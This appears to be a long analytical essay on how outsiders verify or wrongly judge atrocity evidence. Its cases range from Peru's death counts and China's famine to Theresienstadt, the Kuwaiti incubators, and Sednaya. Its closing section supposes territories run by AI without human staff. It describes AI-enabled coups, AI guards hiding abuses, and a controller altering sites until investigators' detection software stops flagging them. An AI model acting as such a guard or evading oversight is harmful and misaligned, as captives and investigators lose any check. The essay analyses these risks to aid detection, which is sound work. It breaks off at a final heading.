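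Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019) replied using data the commission did not have, from a survey of victims that Peru's women's ministry ran between 2001 and 2006. Adding the survey's names raised the number of Shining Path victims known by name to 17,687, more than one of Rendón's estimates of the total, 15,089. They also argued that his choice of regions biased the result. Lists overlap most where they already include a large share of the victims, so the regions he could use were likely to be those with the fewest victims missing from the lists.

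In his rejoinder, Rendon answered that his main estimate was 18,341, which is above the number of known victims and much closer to that number than the commission's estimate of 31,331. He called the merged data provisional and pointed out that the nine regions contained 44% of the recorded Shining Path killings. He also showed that in 26 regions the commission's chosen models predicted a negative number of Shining Path killings for at least one combination of lists.

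The two-list formula gives a rough check on the Shining Path figures. The older lists named 9,336 of its victims, the ministry named 12,442, and 4,091 were on both:

(9,336 × 12,442) / 4,091 ≈ 28,400

If there had been only 18,341 victims, the ministry would have found about 68% of them, and about 6,300 of the names from the earlier projects should have reappeared on its list. Rendón's figure therefore looks too low, unless the ministry tended to reach different communities from those projects. If it tended to reach the same ones, the true number is above 28,400. Rendón's criticism of the subtraction is stronger than his alternative to it, and the commission seems to have reached a plausible figure for the Shining Path by an unreliable method.

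The ministry's list also made the subtraction unnecessary. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont used all seven lists, which together covered 34,962 different victims, and a newer model that groups victims by how likely each list was to include them. Two of the three ran the calculations, and the third decided how to subdivide regions without seeing the results, so that nobody could choose boundaries to get a particular estimate.

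| Estimate | Total | Shining Path | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission (2003) | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendón (2019) | about 48,000 | 18,341 | more than Shining Path |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, recommended | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, looser assumptions | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

The last two rows use the same data. The recommended estimate starts by assuming that victims were fairly likely to be listed, while the other relies mostly on the data to determine how likely that was. The choice changes the state's figure by about 7,000 and barely affects the Shining Path's. The Shining Path almost certainly killed more people than the state did under the recommended assumptions, and the probability is about 90% under the looser ones.

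Ball had worked on the commission's original study, so this is not a fully independent review. But the ministry compiled its list separately, and that list is the main reason to believe the Shining Path killed more people. The total is less settled. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) applies another model to the conflict and gets 69,970, almost the same as the commission's estimate.

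### China's missing people

A national population is usually easier to count than the victims of a conflict, because governments already record births and deaths. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would have been normal:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

The hard part of estimating excess deaths is deciding how many people would have died anyway. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly and reorganise its peasants into communes. Grain production collapsed, and a famine followed from 1959 to 1961. Peng's *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (1987) uses the average official death rate for 1956 and 1957, 11.1 per thousand people, as its baseline. By 1960 the official rate was 25.4. In a country of about 660 million people, the difference is roughly 9.4 million extra deaths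 in one year.

From 1958 to 1962, the excess adds up to 21.8 per thousand, or about 14.4 million deaths. Peng cites an estimate that officials recorded only about 64% of deaths in that period. If their records had been equally incomplete before the famine, the true excess would be 14.4 million divided by 0.64, or about 22.5 million. If they had recorded 80% of deaths before the famine, it would be about 34 million. Nobody knows exactly how much worse the recording became, which is one reason serious estimates differ by many millions.

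The baseline is also debatable. China's death rate had fallen from 20 per thousand in 1949 to 10.8 in 1957 and would probably have kept falling. Peng acknowledges that holding the rate constant may understate excess deaths.

Births fell too. Before the famine, Chinese women had an average of about 5.6 children by age 39. At 1961 birth rates, they would have had about 3.1. Peng estimates that around 25 million births were lost or postponed between 1958 and 1962. Adding these to the excess deaths would greatly exaggerate how many people the famine killed.

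Outsiders learned the scale of China's 1958-61 famine only two decades later. Until then, according to the World Bank's *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982*, they had to infer population trends from press reports, eyewitnesses and scraps of official information. The US National Research Council's population committee at first left China out of its country studies, mainly because it had too little data. In July 1982 China held a census, and it also ran a survey that asked one woman in every thousand about the children she had borne. According to Coale's *Rapid Population Change in China, 1952-1982* (1984), detailed results reached foreign demographers at the end of 1983. Within a year, *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984) estimated almost 30 million premature deaths.

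The survey and the 1982 census provided a check on the old death records. Coale used the women's answers to estimate how many children were born each year, then compared each estimate with how many people born that year were still alive at the census. The women's memories and the census have different sources of error from the registers that local officials kept during the famine.

Sun (2016), in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship"*, argues that researchers estimating the famine's deaths have relied on population statistics released in 1983 without examining how officials gathered them during a period of mass migration. Migration does complicate the estimates. Peng reports that over 1.5 million more people left Hunan province than arrived there between 1959 and 1961, so he did not try to correct the provincial figures with the census. But faulty registers can't explain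 why women surveyed in 1982 remembered having so few babies in 1961. Their answers are strong evidence of a nationwide disaster, though they leave the number of deaths uncertain.

Even a perfect figure for excess deaths would not show who was to blame. *Famine in China, 1958-61* attributes the fall in grain output to both natural disaster and government policy. An excess-death figure combines people who starved after a flood with people who starved after officials confiscated their grain.

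### Births in Xinjiang

The Xinjiang figures concern missing births, which makes the question of causes more pressing. ASPI, the Canberra think tank that also surveyed the region's camps, analysed official Chinese birth statistics for 2011 to 2019. In counties where most people belong to minorities, birth rates fell by 43.7% between 2017 and 2018, and over 160,000 fewer babies were born, according to The New Arab's *Drop in China's Xinjiang birthrate is largest in recent history, says UN*. In counties with a Han majority, births rose slightly.

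ASPI's Nathan Ruser called this by far the largest drop he could find in 71 years of United Nations statistics, larger than those during the genocides in Rwanda and Cambodia. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a fall in one part of a country is usually steeper than the national average, and because China's own fertility in 1961 was over 45% below its level before the famine. That fall took about three years, however, and Xinjiang had no famine in 2018.

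China's foreign ministry said that ASPI "fabricates data and distorts facts". According to Egypt Independent, the government attributes changes in birth rates to better health care and economic policy, denies that its birth control rules target any ethnic group, and points out that Xinjiang's Uyghur population grew faster than its Han population between 2010 and 2018. The population claim can be true without explaining the fall in births, since seven years of growth could easily outweigh a collapse at the end. Health and prosperity also tend to change birth rates gradually, and would be an odd explanation for births falling by almost half in minority counties while rising in Han ones.

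The government also says that it applies one family-planning policy nationwide, according to JURIST's *Australia think tank says Chinese birth-control policies toward Uyghurs may constitute genocide* (2021). This could explain more of the pattern, since strict enforcement of the same limit would reduce minority births much more if minority families had been larger. But that explanation would not show that parents had freely chosen to have fewer children.

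Mass detention must have prevented some births by separating couples. The leaked police spreadsheets indicate that about 12% of minority adults in Konasheher were interned or imprisoned. If each detainee had a partner at home, detention could have separated at most about 24% of couples there. If rates were similar elsewhere, detention alone would explain only about half of the fall in births, unless the police detained young adults far more often than older people.

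Documents suggest that coercive birth control was another cause of the fall in births. Zenz (2020) describes internment as a punishment for having too many children, along with quarterly checks that women still had their intrauterine devices (IUDs). The Bridge Initiative, a research project at Georgetown University, reports that the authorities planned to subject over 80% of women of childbearing age in four rural southern prefectures to forced birth control by 2019. The plan and the fall in births are much stronger evidence together than separately, since officials may not have carried out the plan and births may have fallen for other reasons. Women have also described being forcibly sterilised, The Irish Times reported, which strengthens the case further.

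The government's intent is harder to establish. The Genocide Convention covers measures to prevent births within a group, but only if the purpose is to destroy the group in whole or in part. According to Zenz's *End the Dominance of the Uyghur Ethnic Group* (2021), the US government relied mainly on evidence of birth prevention when it declared that year that China was committing genocide. SOAS China Institute's *What can the One Child Policy tell us about the crisis* (2021) presents the measures as a continuation of China's earlier birth-planning campaigns, which used the same tactics. Birth statistics are consistent with either account. We also can't calculate from them how many women officials coerced, because one sterilised woman might otherwise have had three more children and another none.

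### Waiting for the numbers

Peru's commission published its estimate three years after the conflict ended, but most of the victims reported to it had died between 1982 and 1993. Demographers could not measure China's famine until more than 20 years after it ended. ASPI published its findings on Xinjiang in 2021, only three years after the sharpest fall in births, because Chinese officials were still releasing county statistics.

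Population statistics are also too coarse to reveal most camps. If 10% of the prisoners in a camp of 5,000 died every year, 500 people would die there annually. A country of 24 million people with a death rate of nine per thousand has about 216,000 deaths a year, so the camp would raise the total by about 0.2%. A slightly worse flu season could raise it more. Demographers would need figures for the camp itself, which its controller has no reason to publish.

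National statistics are hard to falsify convincingly. If a generation has too few children, later censuses will show too few adults, so a government would have to falsify those censuses consistently as well. Publishing nothing is much easier. In January 1937 a Soviet census counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin's government had expected, partly because of the famine of 1932 and 1933. The government annulled the census and had several of the statisticians responsible arrested and shot. Historians could not study the results properly until around 1990.

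## Staged visits, false alarms and disbelief

Stalin's government hid a census because it disliked the result. Other governments have let outsiders in and arranged what they saw. This is deception, in which the controller leads observers to think a real atrocity did not happen. A false alarm is a report of an atrocity that did not happen. Disbelief is the rejection of true evidence. No single habit protects against all three, because an observer who grows more suspicious of terrible stories will raise fewer false alarms but reject more true reports.

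### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt

Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech) was a fortress town in occupied Bohemia where the Germans held deported Jews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began trying to visit it in 1942. *Theresienstadt 1944*, by the ICRC historian Daniel Palmieri, describes 22 months of negotiation, during which the Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times. They gave permission on 19 June 1944, and the ICRC's delegate arrived four days later.

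The SS had used the delay to prepare. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, prisoners had to repair the streets and plant a lawn and roses in a square previously closed to Jews. Shops, cafés, a bandstand and a playground appeared. Workers improved some ground-floor rooms along the visitors' route, and one building became a school, though no lessons were ever taught there. In May the SS deported 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the town look less crowded. On the day of the visit, it kept disabled people off the streets.

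The ICRC sent Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor who had worked for it since February and had never dealt with civilian prisoners of the Nazis. Two Danish officials went with him because Denmark wanted to know how 466 deported Danish Jews were living. The tour took about eight hours, including lunch. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish administration, gave the visitors manipulated figures on deaths and rations. Palmieri writes that Eppstein was the only inhabitant Rossel could speak to. According to holocaust.cz, the delegates could talk to the Danish prisoners, but neither source describes a private interview.

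Rossel's report follows the headings he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, such as housing, food and medical care, and the SS had prepared its answers on these subjects. On the most important question, where the prisoners went next, Rossel reported that Theresienstadt was a "final camp" from which the authorities did not normally send anyone elsewhere. The authorities had sent 7,500 people away the month before, and they deported over 18,000 more to Auschwitz that autumn. Vrba and Wetzler had already described the murder of earlier Theresienstadt deportees at Birkenau.

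Palmieri argues that Rossel saw through the performance and tried to say so indirectly. Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in the report and noted that the ghetto had food unobtainable in Prague. Five of his 38 photographs show a fire drill, and another shows part of a concert audience looking at the camera instead of the orchestra. The food is a real clue, but the audience is a poor one because people often look at cameras. Irony can't explain the false statement about deportations, and Rossel still defended the report when the film director Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979. Even if Palmieri is right about what Rossel thought, anyone who took the report literally would have been reassured.

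The two Danes wrote more sympathetically about the prisoners but did not uncover the deception. The three visitors agreed because they had watched the same performance, so their agreement was not evidence that their accounts were accurate.

### Guided tours of Xinjiang

The Chinese government has also invited foreigners into its camps. The Irish Times' *China defends Xinjiang camps as it takes reporters on tour* describes visits to three centres, in Kashgar, Hotan and Karakax. WJCT's *Uighurs Held For ‘Extremist Thoughts’ They Didn’t Know They Had* reports that on another tour, two dozen detainees in ethnic costume, some as old as 40, sang "If You're Happy and You Know It". FASPE, a fellowship programme in professional ethics, quotes the Bloomberg reporter Peter Martin, who could not speak independently to any resident or travel without being followed.

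These tours revealed more than the one at Theresienstadt, partly because outsiders had satellite images. The BBC's *Searching for truth in China's Uighur 're-education' camps* reports that the images showed, before the BBC team went in, that the authorities had recently removed much of the security equipment. The team also filmed graffiti and later had it translated, including the line "Oh my heart don't break".

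The authorities had also set themselves a harder task than the SS had, because they wanted visitors to believe that the camps were not prisons and so had to explain why people were there. Officials told the BBC that the detainees were "almost criminals" who could choose between a court hearing and the centre, which undermines the claim that the detainees had volunteered. The BBC also asked a man who had been there for eight months how many people he had seen graduate. He paused and said he had no idea. His answer is weaker evidence, because he might have been frightened or might not have known.

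Olsi Jazexhi's account is harder to dismiss as hostile because the Chinese embassy in Albania invited him in 2019 along with other "China-friendly journalists". Detainees told him that the authorities had locked them up for acts such as reading the Quran or encouraging others to pray, and he left shocked, according to Index on Censorship's *Junket journalism is taking off in China* (2022).

Democracies stage visits too. The BBC recalls a 2004 press tour of Abu Ghraib, the US-run prison in Iraq, during which escorts herded reporters away from detainees who were shouting to them and, in some cases, waving prosthetic legs.

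### What a visit must allow

A visit is informative only if a brutal camp would probably have looked different from a decent one. Suppose a decent institution always makes a good impression, and a brutal camp with months to prepare does so 95% of the time. A good impression then multiplies the odds that the place is decent by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If a brutal camp fools an unannounced visitor only 20% of the time, a good impression multiplies the odds by five. Three surprise visits that all leave a good impression would multiply them by 125, if the guards don't get better at hiding things after the first.

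Visitors also have to choose which sites they see. Human Rights Watch's *China's Xinjiang Tour Should Have Fooled No One* (2019) calls for free access to whichever camps the experts want to inspect, not just the ones Beijing offers. If four of a region's 40 camps were showpieces, officials choosing three for a tour could pick showpieces every time, while a visitor choosing three at random would see only showpieces about once in 2,470 attempts.

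Private interviews can partly make up for a lack of surprise. The ICRC announced its visits to prisoner-of-war camps in advance, which gave guards time to improve conditions, so it normally insisted on speaking to prisoners alone. But prisoners will say little if they expect to be punished after the visitor leaves. Rakhima Senbay, who says she spent a year in a Xinjiang camp for having WhatsApp on her phone, told the BBC that staff threatened detainees before journalists came. Staff said anyone who spoke out would go "to a place worse than this", according to Turkistan Times' *‘Everyone is scared’*.

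Repeat visits give such witnesses some protection, because the visitor can ask for them by name next time. They also reveal disappearances. A delegate who had listed the inhabitants of Theresienstadt in June 1944 and returned in November would have found thousands of them missing, even if the grounds still looked well kept.

### The Kuwaiti incubators

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and kept independent investigators out. On 10 October a 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, spoke to the human rights caucus of the US Congress. She said she had seen Iraqi soldiers at al-Addan hospital take 15 babies out of incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". In December Amnesty International quoted an anonymous source who said that 312 babies had died this way at another hospital. President George Bush repeated the allegation in the months before the war, and several senators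 cited it when they voted to authorise force.

The allegation was almost certainly false. Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) reports that investigators who reached the hospitals in March 1991 found all the incubators accounted for at the Maternity Hospital, the country's largest. Al-Addan had about 25, as many as before the invasion. Staff who had worked in the relevant wards denied that anything of the kind had happened there. Amnesty's own investigators found "no reliable evidence" for the story.

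Cemetery records suggested how the story might have started. On 24 August 1990, workers at al-Rigga cemetery buried 30 infants, more than they usually buried in a month. But 19 had died before the invasion. Families had fled without collecting the bodies, and the hospital morgues had filled. More newborns than usual probably did die during the occupation, because nurses had left and supplies ran short.

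Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts much earlier. Kuwait had only about 200 incubators, and about 20% of those at the Maternity Hospital were probably in use. If other hospitals used theirs at a similar rate, around 40 babies were in incubators nationwide, not 312. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times (1991) made a similar point on 17 January, just as the war began, noting that one of the largest hospitals in Los Angeles had 13.

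Several witnesses seemed to support one another, but many of them worked for the Kuwaiti government. The public did not learn until long after the war that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm working for a group funded by the Kuwaiti government, had helped organise the hearing. A supposed surgeon who told the UN Security Council about burying babies was an orthodontist who did not know how they had died. Kuwaiti health workers told Middle East Watch that groups linked to the government had asked them not to speak out unless they would endorse the story. As with North Korea, the public heard from a filtered set of witnesses, but in this case the accusers had done the filtering.

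The story was easy to believe because Iraqi forces had killed hundreds of people in Kuwait and detained more than ten thousand. It also drew attention away from those crimes.

### Crematorium and hidden cells at Sednaya

Amnesty International estimated that the Syrian authorities executed between 5,000 and 13,000 people at Sednaya, a military prison near Damascus, between 2011 and 2015. In May 2017 the US State Department said that Syria had built a crematorium there to hide the killings. The department released a satellite photograph with an L-shaped building labelled "probable crematorium", Valley News (2017) reported. The evidence included a discharge stack and a roof where snow had melted while the rest of the complex was still covered.

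At the briefing, a reporter objected that the melted snow proved only that one part of the building was warmer than the rest. Stuart Jones, the official presenting the images, replied that they were "consistent" with a crematorium, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The reporter had the better argument, because the images were also consistent with a kitchen, a laundry or a boiler room. In Scientific American's *How Satellite Images Can Confirm Human Rights Abuses*, the war crimes investigator Eric Stover said the claim needed support from documents, witnesses from inside and physical remains.

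None of the former guards and inmates Amnesty interviewed had mentioned a crematorium, and escapees said that the guards buried bodies outside the prison. But several Syrians told the *New York Times* that they had seen bodies burning or noticed a suspicious smell.

Rebels captured the prison on 8 December 2024. The White Helmets, Syria's volunteer rescue service, then searched all of it and reported no crematorium, though they were looking for living prisoners. Reuters' *Assad government secretly moved mass grave to cover up killings* (2025) describes the army's secret reburials at Dhumair. These are also evidence against a crematorium, since a government that could burn its victims in large numbers would have had less need to move them. The crematorium claim therefore looks doubtful, but nobody has disproved it.

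After Sednaya prison fell, many families believed a rumour that their relatives were still alive in sealed underground rooms. An association of former detainees said on 9 December that the last prisoner had left at 11 a.m. the day before, according to Levant News' *Siyadna Prison Detainees and Missing Persons Association* (2024). Middle East Eye's *Syrian rescuers pursue search amid rumours of hidden prisoners in Sednaya* (2024) describes how people kept searching anyway.

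The White Helmets' *Statement on the Conclusion of Search Operations for Possible Remaining Detainees* describes a search of Saydnaya prison by five teams, two of them with dogs, working with people who knew the building. They checked ventilation shafts, sewers, water pipes, electrical wiring and camera cables, and found no hidden rooms. This is strong evidence that no prisoners were hidden there, because people can't live underground for long without air and water. A Turkish rescue team searched separately and also found nobody, according to Arab News' *Turkish rescuers end search of Syria’s Saydnaya prison* (2024).

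The search was still worth making, because even a 2% chance that a hundred people were suffocating below the floor would justify a few days' work by five teams. The harm came from uncontrolled digging, which the White Helmets warned could destroy evidence of what had happened to the missing.

After the prison fell, another story spread that guards had crushed bodies in a "human press". Former detainees say it was a woodworking press. In *Sednaya Prison* (2025), an essay for Syria in Transition, the novelist Mona Abboud warns that deniers now use such errors to cast doubt on the documented killings. She suspects that some people exaggerate deliberately so that others can later expose the exaggeration. She gives no evidence for this, and desperate families and social media would be enough to explain the rumours.

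### The Riegner telegram and Jan Karski

On 8 August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, who worked for the World Jewish Congress in Geneva, gave the US and British consulates an urgent message. A German industrialist with high-level connections had reported that Hitler's headquarters was considering a plan to deport between 3.5 and 4 million Jews to the east and kill them, possibly with prussic acid. Riegner added that he could not confirm this.

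US officials thought Riegner's message was a wild rumour and did not forward it to its intended recipient, the American Jewish leader Rabbi Stephen Wise. Wise received it from London about three weeks later. The State Department then asked him not to publish it until the department had made its own enquiries, and he announced the news on 24 November. The informant had been wrong about the timing, since the Germans had been murdering Jews on a huge scale for more than a year, but right about the poison, which the SS used at Auschwitz as Zyklon B.

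Checking first was a reasonable rule, and it would have stopped the incubator story. But in 1942 it delayed publication of Riegner's message by three and a half months, during the deadliest period of the Holocaust. Officials could have published the message with Riegner's own caveat.

Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, had been inside the Warsaw ghetto. He took his account to London and then, in mid-1943, to Washington. In London, Lord Selborne, a British minister, compared the account to First World War rumours that German soldiers had smashed the skulls of Belgian babies. Selborne said the government had known the rumours were false but let them spread because they were good for morale. According to the journalist Andrew Nagorski, Karski concluded that Selborne took his report for propaganda too. German troops had in fact killed thousands of Belgian civilians in 1914, but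 people remembered the false stories about babies.

Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court, asked Karski several technical questions and then said, "I am unable to believe what you have told me", as Karski recalled in an account published by Stanford News. When the Polish ambassador protested, Frankfurter answered that he was not calling Karski a liar. Karski thought such reports failed because the facts were "beyond the human imagination", according to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing*.

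The UN commission on North Korea drew the same distinction, but compared each account with other evidence. Suppose Frankfurter had started with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a government would try to murder an entire people, and that Karski's testimony multiplied those odds by 1,000. The probability would have been only about 9%. A second, independent report of the same strength would have raised it to 99%. Frankfurter had far more than one report, because the Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination in December 1942.

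### Walter Duranty and Gareth Jones

In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist who spoke Russian, got off a train in Soviet Ukraine and walked from village to village. He chose his own route, arrived without warning and talked to peasants with no official present, so his journey met every condition for an informative visit except repetition. At the end of the month he told reporters in Berlin that there was a famine.

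Walter Duranty, the *New York Times* correspondent in Moscow, contradicted him two days later. He said he had made enquiries at Soviet ministries and foreign embassies, and wrote that there was "no actual starvation or deaths from starvation", but that many people were dying of diseases caused by malnutrition. This was close to what Cohen calls interpretive denial. Duranty had won a Pulitzer Prize the year before, and many readers must have trusted an experienced resident over a young visitor.

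Living in Moscow gave Duranty knowledge, but it also gave him reasons to be cautious. Soviet censors read foreign correspondents' telegrams, and the government decided who could stay. In a letter to the newspaper that May, Jones said censorship had made the correspondents experts in euphemism. In September, after a trip to Ukraine, Duranty told British diplomats that as many as 10 million people might have died from lack of food. Historians' estimates for the whole Soviet Union mostly fall between 5 and 9 million. Editors could have relied less on the two men's reputations and more on how each had obtained his information.

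### Synthetic images

Anyone can now make a convincing picture of an atrocity in seconds, which makes false alarms easier to create and lets deniers dismiss real pictures as fake. In a 2025 study by Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of whether an image was real or AI-generated, and 62% of the judgements were right. If people were equally good at recognising both kinds, one person's opinion that a picture is real multiplies the odds that it is real by only about 1.6 (62% divided by 38%). They did best with portraits and worse with landscapes, which is a problem for judging pictures of graves and camps.

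Software can mislead people too. In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about an AFP news agency photograph of an emaciated nine-year-old girl in Gaza. Grok wrongly identified it as taken in Yemen in 2018, and critics then accused a French member of parliament, who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Automated detectors of AI images can also mislabel genuine photographs. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of them would flag about 660 of the 33,000 in the Damascus Dossier, and a denier could cite just a few of those to cast doubt on the rest.

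Politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in the *American Political Science Review*, tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The false denials increased support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before video generators could produce convincing footage, so false denials of video evidence may work better today. They also concerned embarrassing remarks by politicians, and people may react differently to mass killing.

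### The Berkeley Protocol

The main international guide to handling such material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and Stover's centre at the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020. It covers material that anyone can see, request or buy, such as social media videos and commercial satellite images. It sets standards for how investigators work but lets courts and commissions decide how much proof is enough.

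Under the protocol, investigators should save the picture along with its web address, the page's source code, any metadata, and a record of who collected it and when. They should also compute a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the same one the investigator collected, but not that the picture is genuine.

Investigators therefore have to verify each item's source (who posted it, and whether that person could have been there), file (its metadata and any signs of editing) and content (whether buildings, shadows and weather fit the claimed place and time). Under the protocol, they should also consider other explanations, protect the people who supplied the material or appear in it, and be open about their methods and the limits of what they know.

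In 2017 Stover thought faking all the small details in a photograph would take "an awful lot of work". Image generators have since removed most of that work for a single picture. But a forger still can't easily change what other people's cameras recorded, such as the satellite image that matched the execution video from El Fasher.

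## Territories run by AI without human staff

An AI-run territory is a closed domain in which AI systems, including any robots they operate, do the guarding, administration and record-keeping. Its controller could be one person, a small group or an AI system. No such territory exists yet, but it would have far fewer people who could escape or leak evidence. Many of the atrocities described so far came to light through such people. A Syrian photographer copied his files, a North Korean guard crossed the border, and two prisoners escaped from Auschwitz and described its gas chambers.

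States that use AI for surveillance still employ people, so they are not AI-run in this sense. The surveillance platform in Xinjiang flags residents to the police, but officers make the arrests. One camp in Konasheher had 331 police staff. Software can monitor these officers and make leaking more dangerous, but any of them might still leak information later.

The argument that an AI-run territory could hide how it treats its captives has four premises:

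1. Outsiders have learned how guards treat captives mainly from people who were inside.
2. An AI-run territory employs nobody who could defect, leak a file or confess.
3. Its controller can stop captives from leaving or sending messages.
4. Physical traces show where a site is much better than they show what happens to the people in it.

If all four hold, outsiders would know where the sites are but little of what happens in them.

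Researchers depend on a handful of former prisoners and guards for what they know of conditions in North Korea's camps, which supports the premise about insiders. Kim and colleagues' institute estimated in a 2013 study that the camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people. They report that researchers conducted additional interviews for the study with only six people: four former prisoners, one former staff member and one relative of staff.

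### Camp 16 and its one guard

North Korea's Camp 16 is the closest real case to a territory run by AI without human staff, because no prisoner is known to have left it and testified. In April 2012 a blogger collected all the public information he could find about the camp. There were still no known eyewitness accounts of conditions there at the time, according to One Free Korea's *Former Camp 16 Guard* (2013), despite an unconfirmed report that 120 prisoners had escaped in 2006.

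In November 2013 Amnesty International interviewed a man it called Mr Lee, who had been a security official at Camp 16 from the 1980s until the mid-1990s. CBS News' *New satellite images show North Korea continues expansion of labor camps* reports that he described guards forcing prisoners to dig their own graves before killing them. Amnesty International USA's *These Images Don't Lie* also quotes him as saying that officials raped women and then had them killed because "the secret could not get out".

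According to Lee, the officials killed these witnesses, but one of the officials later revealed the secret. Satellite images had shown Camp 16's mines, farms and new housing, but not these killings. Lee's evidence is limited because he is one man and left about 30 years ago. Without it, however, outsiders would have had to infer everything about the prisoners' treatment from other camps.

Camp 16's record suggests that human guards can already prevent almost all escapes. HRNK has satellite evidence that the camp has operated since at least 1983. If it held about 20,000 people throughout the following 40 years, that is 800,000 prisoner-years without a known escapee. The chance that a given prisoner would get out and reach outsiders in a given year was therefore very probably below about 1 in 270,000 (three divided by 800,000, the usual 95% upper limit when no events have been observed). The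 premise about captives therefore needs no advanced technology, but automation would also remove people like Lee.

A 5.2 km road runs from a tunnel at the Punggye-ri nuclear test site to the camp's perimeter, and its purpose is unknown. HRNK suggests four possible uses: taking prisoners to work at the site, placing monitoring equipment, surveying the rock, and patrolling. Nearly 20 years of images have not settled the question, and no guard or prisoner has given a first-hand account of the road. One insider, such as a driver who had used the road, could probably explain its purpose quickly.

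Even the number of prisoners is uncertain. Amnesty International UK gives an estimate of 20,000 for 2011, HRNK cites a later one of 28,700, and CBS News reports a range from 5,000 to 50,000.

### Would there really be no people?

A territory could run without human staff only if AI could do far more than it can today. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this spreads power through society. If AI systems surpassed human experts and robots could do physical work, a ruler could replace all these people.

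Cost might not stop a ruler from replacing human guards with robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. HRNK counts 35 guard positions at Camp 16. At $1 an hour, keeping one robot at each position day and night would cost about $307,000 a year. Robots can't yet do everything a guard does, so this is an estimate of what a future ruler might pay.

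Some people would still know something about the territory. Builders would remember what they built, and engineers may know what they trained the guards to do. If the controller automated an existing camp, its former staff could describe how it worked before they left, but their knowledge would become outdated, as Lee's has. Forethought also describes how the head of an AI company could have AI systems train their successors without any other human knowing, in which case no engineer would know what the guards were trained to do.

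Records would probably be plentiful, since robots that navigate by camera produce a lot of video. A hacker who got in might copy more than Zenz received from Xinjiang. But the other ways secret files have got out look less promising. There would be no photographer to carry copies across a border, and no clerk who had kept a printout at home when the controller ordered a deletion. Outsiders could capture the archive if the controller lost power, but Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI systems might stay in power indefinitely.

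### Towers, food and heat

Some evidence of past atrocities did not depend on insiders. The Yale lab used satellite images to find clusters of bodies in El Fasher, and demographers measured China's famine from a census and a survey. If an AI running a territory killed people outdoors, the killings could leave similar traces, although a careful controller would kill them indoors.

If the controller had taken captives from outside the territory, their relatives would also notice. The relatives could list the missing, and censuses in the captives' home regions would show a gap. But nobody outside would have listed captives born inside the territory, the way Shin Dong-hyuk was born in a North Korean prison camp.

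The sites may be harder to find than the argument implies, because much of what analysts look for exists to serve human guards. Kim and colleagues identify a security headquarters, battalion buildings, and a staff village in their images of Camp 16. Killing's team searched near towns in Xinjiang partly because guards want schools and doctors nearby. Robots need none of these facilities, and cameras or drones could replace the watchtowers. From above, an AI-run camp might look like a warehouse estate with unusually secure fences, and analysts would have no known examples to compare it with.

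Because AI staff don't eat, food supplies would be a better clue to whether captives are being fed than they are at an ordinary camp, where guards and their families eat an unknown share. Twenty thousand captives who each need about 2,000 kilocalories a day would need roughly 4,200 tonnes of grain a year. If the territory grew no food and its suppliers' customs records showed only 2,100 tonnes arriving, either the other half was coming from somewhere else or the captives were starving.

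This calculation works only if outsiders know how many captives there are, since 2,100 tonnes would also feed 10,000 people properly. It fails completely if the territory grows its own food, as Camp 16 seems to do at least in part. A controller that supplied itself would also leave far less evidence than one that traded widely, which would leave records in other countries and meet people who could describe its ports.

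Heat would be even weaker evidence of how captives are treated. A person gives off about 100 watts, so 20,000 captives would produce two megawatts, about as much as a modest factory. As with the melted snow at Sednaya, analysts can't tell from a warm roof whether a building is a dormitory or a workshop. Large computers produce far more heat, which matters for finding hidden data centres.

### AI on the investigators' side

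Outsiders would have AI too, which would make searching much faster. Alison Killing checked 10,000 places in a week. At that rate, checking all 5 million blank tiles on Baidu's maps would have taken her nearly ten years. Software could screen every tile, including the remote ones that her team left out.

Because camps are rare, most of the places the software flagged would still be harmless. Suppose it flagged 95% of camps and 2% of everything else, like the checklist in the earlier example. If 428 of the 5 million tiles covered camps, it would flag about 407 of them, along with 100,000 harmless places. Alison Killing could have checked all of these in about ten weeks, which is slow but possible, unlike the ten years needed to check every tile.

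AI could also help with leaked records. Journalists examined only a small sample of the photographs in the Damascus Dossier. Software could describe every photograph, and people could then check a random sample of the descriptions to measure the error rate. Software could also compare names spelled differently on several lists of victims, a job that took a team of 18 people in Peru.

AI makes it easier to search for evidence, but it can only find evidence that has already left the territory. No program can tell what a guard did under a roof from a picture of the roof. The controller could also run the investigators' software on images of its own camps and alter the buildings until the software stopped flagging them. AI therefore helps outsiders most against a controller that is careless or has already left a long trail of images and documents.

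### Would AI staff report an atrocity?

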